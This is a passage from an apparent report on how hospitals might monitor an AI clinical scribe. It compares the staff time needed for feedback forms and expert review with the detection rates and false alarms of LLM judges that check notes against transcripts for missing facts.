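Expert review takes a lot of clinicians' time. Canvas's clinicians needed a median of 18 minutes to review a case and write its rubric. At that pace, 598 transcripts would take 179 hours, although reading them without writing rubrics should be faster. If each of the three staff forms takes two minutes, the forms for 500 discharges would take 50 hours, and 13 investigations at two hours each would add 26. On these assumptions the feedback scheme takes less staff time, but its 76-hour total leaves out the patients' time and the outside body's fee.

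Survey fatigue is a reason to keep the sample small. If 100 nurses share 500 forms a year, each gets five. A form for every discharge would mean 100 per nurse, nearly all about encounters in which nothing went wrong, and nurses would soon tick "no" without reading the questions.

Hospitals should also avoid asking people for information that the system's logs already contain. Automated log checks cover every encounter and cost almost nothing to run once they are set up. If the log records delivery times reliably, hospitals can remove the question about late instructions from the nurses' form.

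Language models can also check the assistant's documents against the conversation, but they are poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of automated judge on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered information, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and guessing would score 50%. The judges improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of good notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

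The table applies those rates to the assistant's 10,000 encounters, 50 of which contain an omission.

| Method | Failures found, of 50 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Fact-by-fact check, stricter method | 12 | 269 | 4% |
| Fact-by-fact check, more sensitive method | 18 | 617 | 3% |

The automated checks find four to six times as many failures as staff do, but somebody has to look through hundreds of false alarms. A much larger share of the flags are correct when failures are common. At the 15.4% omission rate in *One note in three*, about 62% of the stricter method's flags would be correct. The benchmark's cut-offs for flagging a note didn't carry over to commercial scribes' notes, so each hospital would have to recalibrate them.

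Automated judges may also differ from doctors in the errors they flag. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), doctors found errors in 57 of 100 messages, and two versions of an automated judge found errors in 43 and 36. Doctors flagged more problems with clinical reasoning and fewer with communication than the automated judge did. Like an expert reader, a judge that reads only the transcript also misses problems the transcript doesn't record, such as a broken speaker.

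Software might be most useful for deciding whom to ask for feedback. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* describes a model trained to predict, before a hospital's AI system answered a question, whether the user would reject the answer. Given one rejected and one accepted answer, the model ranked the rejected one as riskier about 72% of the time. A hospital could send more feedback forms to people whose encounters look risky. It could still choose some recipients at random, because the model learned from the few users who gave feedback and may miss the problems of those who didn't.
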